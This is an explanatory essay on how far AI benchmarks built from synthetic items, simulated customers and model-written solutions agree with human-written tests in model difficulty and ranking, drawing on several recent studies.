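A perfect answer key ensures only that a benchmark scores its own items correctly. The defender's fourth premise, that success on these items is evidence of success on the real task, can still be false. In a similar case, Lample and Charton's network did very well on one set of integrals with a correct answer key but failed most of another such set.

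Someone who defends a set of synthetic items may be claiming that the items are valid, that they are as hard as real ones, or that they put models in the same order. An item is valid if it meets its specification, which usually includes having a right answer. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, measure these properties separately for tests of AI agents. To compare difficulty, they run $h$ agents on real and synthetic tasks and average the gaps between their success rates:

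$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} |p_j - q_j| ,$$

where $p_j$ is agent $j$'s success rate on the real tasks and $q_j$ its rate on the synthetic ones. To compare rankings, they use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose three agents complete 40%, 50% and 60% of the real tasks. On one synthetic benchmark they score 70%, 80% and 90%, so the average gap between synthetic and real scores is 30 points and the rank correlation is 1. On another they score 60%, 50% and 40%, so the average gap is 13 points but the rank correlation is −1. The first benchmark is better for choosing an agent, despite its larger gap, because it ranks the agents in the correct order.

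### Valid questions that models find easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had a language model recreate two human-written reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both ask questions about Wikipedia passages.

CondaQA pairs each question with four versions of a passage. For example, a passage might say that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car, and the question might ask whether he can still play the guitar. He can, but an edited version might say that the guitar burned too, which changes the answer. Other edits reword the negation or remove it. A model passes the set only if it answers the question correctly for all four versions.

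Gill and colleagues generated the questions with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. Instructions written for human workers made poor prompts. With one set, only 3 of 16 CondaQA questions were valid. After revising the prompts several times, the researchers had the model write eight questions for each passage, then used further model calls to discard those that broke the guidelines. One of the researchers judged the final results.

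| Generated material | Valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8% |
| CondaQA edits that reword the negation | 96.5% |
| CondaQA edits that change what is negated | 88.6% |
| CondaQA edits that remove the negation | 98.2% |
| DROP questions | 88.7% |
| DROP questions with an added reasoning step | 65.0% |
| DROP edits that change the order or dates of events | 86.0% |

Next, 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students compared generated items with human-written ones and chose whichever better met the guidelines. Out of 31 comparisons of CondaQA questions, they preferred the generated one 11 times and the human one 10 times. For DROP questions the count was 8 to 6, with more than half of the comparisons tied. Human writers were clearly better only at adding a reasoning step to a DROP question, by 11 to 6. The researchers also judged more of the generated questions valid than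 of the originals. Reading the items would therefore have given little reason to worry about them.

Gill and colleagues then tested five models on both versions. For the generated version, they used only valid items on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. The table shows the percentage of CondaQA bundles the models passed and a DROP score out of 100 that measures overlap with the recorded answer.

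| | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

On DROP, the generated questions raised every model's score by 17 to 24 points but left their ranking unchanged. On the CondaQA bundles, Llama fell from first place to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

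Two DROP questions on the same passage about a football game show how a valid item can be too easy. The human-written question asks how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, so a model has to find both and subtract. The generated question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which a model can answer without counting because the passage describes his last one as his second of the game.

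The evidence on rankings is weaker than the evidence on difficulty. Each version had only about 44 bundles, and Llama beat o3-mini by four bundles on the human-written one. When Gill and colleagues asked about each passage in a separate conversation, o3-mini came first on both versions, though other models still ranked differently on the two.

The size of the difficulty gap is also uncertain, because the human-written DROP sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The generated questions were much easier than the human-written ones about the same passages, but perhaps no easier than a typical DROP question. Removing questions on which people disagreed may also have made the generated set easier.

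### When rankings carry over

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took 100 passages from each of twelve existing question sets and had language models write new questions from them. The models being tested answered these questions without seeing the passages. Their rankings on the generated multiple-choice questions correlated at 0.91 with their rankings on the human-written ones. For open-ended questions, the correlation was 0.61.

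The results may differ from Gill and colleagues' because the two tests measure different things. A model that cannot see the passage mostly has to recall a fact, and a generated question about a fact may be about as hard as a human-written one. When the model can see the passage, a question's difficulty depends on how cleverly the writer uses the passage.

There are also two reasons to give the 0.91 less weight. Majurski and Matuszek compared models of very different sizes, which are easy to rank. A language model had also reworded most of their human-written questions to make sense without the passage and had written the incorrect answer options, which may have made these questions more like the generated ones.

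Results also depend on which model writes the questions. In an earlier version of the study, questions written by Llama 4 Maverick gave a rank correlation of 0.95, but those by GPT-4.1-mini gave only 0.61. GPT-4.1-mini wrote long, detailed questions that were too easy for the tested models. *BenchBench* (2026), which had several models design tests, likewise found that agreement with a reference ranking varied sharply between settings. Majurski and Matuszek consider their method not yet suitable for the most advanced models.

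In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) tested whether rankings of embedding models on synthetic documents carry over to real texts in library cataloging. Language models wrote 62,899 documents, each on a subject chosen beforehand from 21 broad Library of Congress classes. The embedding models turned each text into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier used those numbers to predict the subject. For comparison, Bommarito used real catalog records and passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of digitized books.

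Across 24 models, rankings on the synthetic documents correlated at 0.87 with rankings on the book passages and at 0.77 with rankings on the catalog records. Rankings on the two real collections correlated with each other at 0.96. The scores themselves did not carry over. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 21 of the models averaged 0.80 on the synthetic documents, 0.43 on the books and 0.52 on the catalog records.

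Leakage explains only a little of this gap. About 19% of the synthetic documents named their own subject class in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the book passages. Deleting words that matched a document's labels lowered the average score by 3.4 points out of 100 on the synthetic documents and 1.2 on the books. Leakage hardly affected the models' ranking, because it helped nearly all of them by similar amounts.

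Bommarito wrote down a criterion for agreement before trying three other versions of the subject task. At least three of the four versions had to show a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. All four passed against both real collections. However, leaving out three weak models lowered the smallest correlation to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. The models were small, with at most about 600 million parameters, and the real collections could be used to test only the subject labels, not others such as genre or audience.

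Two evaluations can rank models differently even when they use the same items. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its results with those of the evaluation suite HELM on 14 shared benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on the four benchmarks that require a free-form answer to match a label exactly, and 0.74 on the other ten. The low correlation on those four is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the study's did not. These figures are rough because the two evaluations had only three models in common, but they suggest that a low correlation between synthetic and human-written tests may come from prompts or scoring instead of the items.

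### Tuning a system and choosing a model

Many companies use a search tool to find relevant passages in their documents and a language model to write answers from them. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether synthetic questions could help developers choose between versions of such a system. They used two public question sets and two sets of real user questions from the software company Pega. For each set, GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions with answers.

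They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In one experiment, they varied only the search settings, such as returning one, five or ten passages. Synthetic and human questions ranked the four settings similarly, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.84 on three common measures of answer quality. Four settings make six pairs, so a correlation of 0.67 corresponds to the two rankings disagreeing on one pair.

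The other experiment compared five language models with the search settings fixed. This time, the rankings from synthetic and real questions often differed, and on some measures the synthetic questions reversed the order.

van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than those of real users, and that GPT-4o may have written questions and answers in a style that favored it. Such biases matter less when every version of the system uses the same language model. But the search comparison was also easier, because returning more passages usually improved the answers to both kinds of question. It would take a closer contest between settings to show how well synthetic questions can tune a search tool.

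Even there, the top search result was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, whereas real users' questions often needed several results. On the one measure that reflected this difference, the average correlation was only 0.08.

### Simulated customers

Some tests of agents simulate the user. τ-bench, for example, tests customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more similar to one another. They volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong.

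*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing one simulated customer with another can change an agent's success rate by as much as 9 percentage points. It also compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with people on hard tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones. Subtracting the error measured on moderately difficult tasks from the scores on hard tasks would therefore make those scores less accurate.

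### Judges that do well on synthetic work

To measure how often a judge makes mistakes, an evaluator can test it on synthetic work. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics grading in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, then had language models write 224 more, imitating students. Experts marked both sets in the same way, and four models graded them using the official marking scheme.

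| Judge | Exact mark, synthetic | Exact mark, students | Off by two points or more, synthetic | Off by two points or more, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work than on the synthetic solutions. Testing Gemini 3 Pro only on synthetic solutions would have underestimated its rate of serious errors by more than half. But the judges' ranking stayed the same, except that the top two swapped places.

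People could mark the students' answers fairly consistently. When a second person marked 50 of them, the two marks matched 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The synthetic solutions also contained mistakes, and Mao and colleagues analyzed 328 faulty passages from them and 278 from the students' answers. The models' mistakes fell into tighter groups, while the students' were more varied and harder for a language model to predict.

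Untidy presentation explains little of the difference. Mao and colleagues had a model rewrite 72 student answers that the judge had badly misgraded, using a standard format and leaving the reasoning unchanged. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them. Different instructions and worked grading examples did not help much either. The study used only 14 problems, so it cannot show how large the gap is in other subjects, but it is a reason to distrust error rates measured on model-written mistakes.

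### Where nobody can check

All of these studies needed people to supply answers, marks or a human-written test. Evaluators don't have these for hard-to-judge tasks, so they cannot measure whether scores carry over and can only extrapolate from tasks that people can judge.

The extrapolation is most reasonable when the hard task differs from the easy one in a single known way. People can count the late payments among 50 real invoices, and with more effort among 500 or 2,000. If models do about equally well on real and generated invoices at each of these sizes, they will probably do so at 10,000. But real invoices may contain rare complications, such as disputed due dates, that matter only in a large pile. Weyuker had the same concern about testing programs on simplified inputs.

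For most tasks, difficulty has several sources, and the best evidence on whether synthetic scores carry over is how their agreement with real results changes as tasks get harder to judge. In an invented example, evaluators pay experts to judge increasingly demanding tasks and record how far two synthetic benchmarks overstate models' real success.

| Time an expert needs to judge one result | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
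|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 8 points | 2 points |
| One hour | 9 points | 6 points |
| One day | 8 points | 11 points |

Benchmark B has the smaller average error, 6.3 points compared with 8.3 for Benchmark A. But A is the better choice for tasks that would take an expert a month to judge, because its error has stayed about the same while B's has grown. Neither trend is certain to continue.

Rankings are harder to follow in this way. On the hardest tasks that people can still judge, weak models may all score close to zero, leaving only a few strong models to compare. If two neighboring models swap ranks, the rank correlation among 24 models hardly changes, but among three it falls from 1 to 0.5. Evaluators would need many strong models, or many tasks, to tell a real loss of agreement from chance.

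They can also compare real and synthetic tasks without judging any results, as Wang and colleagues do with features such as the length of requests, the number of turns in a conversation and the tools required. A large mismatch would be a warning that scores may not carry over, but a close match would be weaker evidence that they do. Gill and colleagues' synthetic questions followed the guidelines closely and were still easier than the human-written ones.

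A more demanding test uses synthetic scores to predict results on tasks just beyond what people normally judge, then checks the predictions against a few very expensive judgments. Evaluators should fix the prediction and the standard for success beforehand, as Bommarito did for most of the comparisons. A few judgments could expose a large error, though they could not establish that the benchmark works for all such tasks.

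Some of the existing evidence counts against extrapolating. The error from simulated customers changed direction as tasks got harder. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, agreement was lower for open-ended questions, which resemble many hard-to-judge tasks more closely than multiple-choice questions do. Earlier measurements of agreement may also stop applying if developers train models on items from the same generator. Alfarano and colleagues found that a few hundred examples can raise a score greatly, but the model's real performance might not improve as much.

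Even a steady trend is not enough to show that benchmark scores carry over to questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a bail decision is fair, because these questions have no real success rate for the benchmark to predict.
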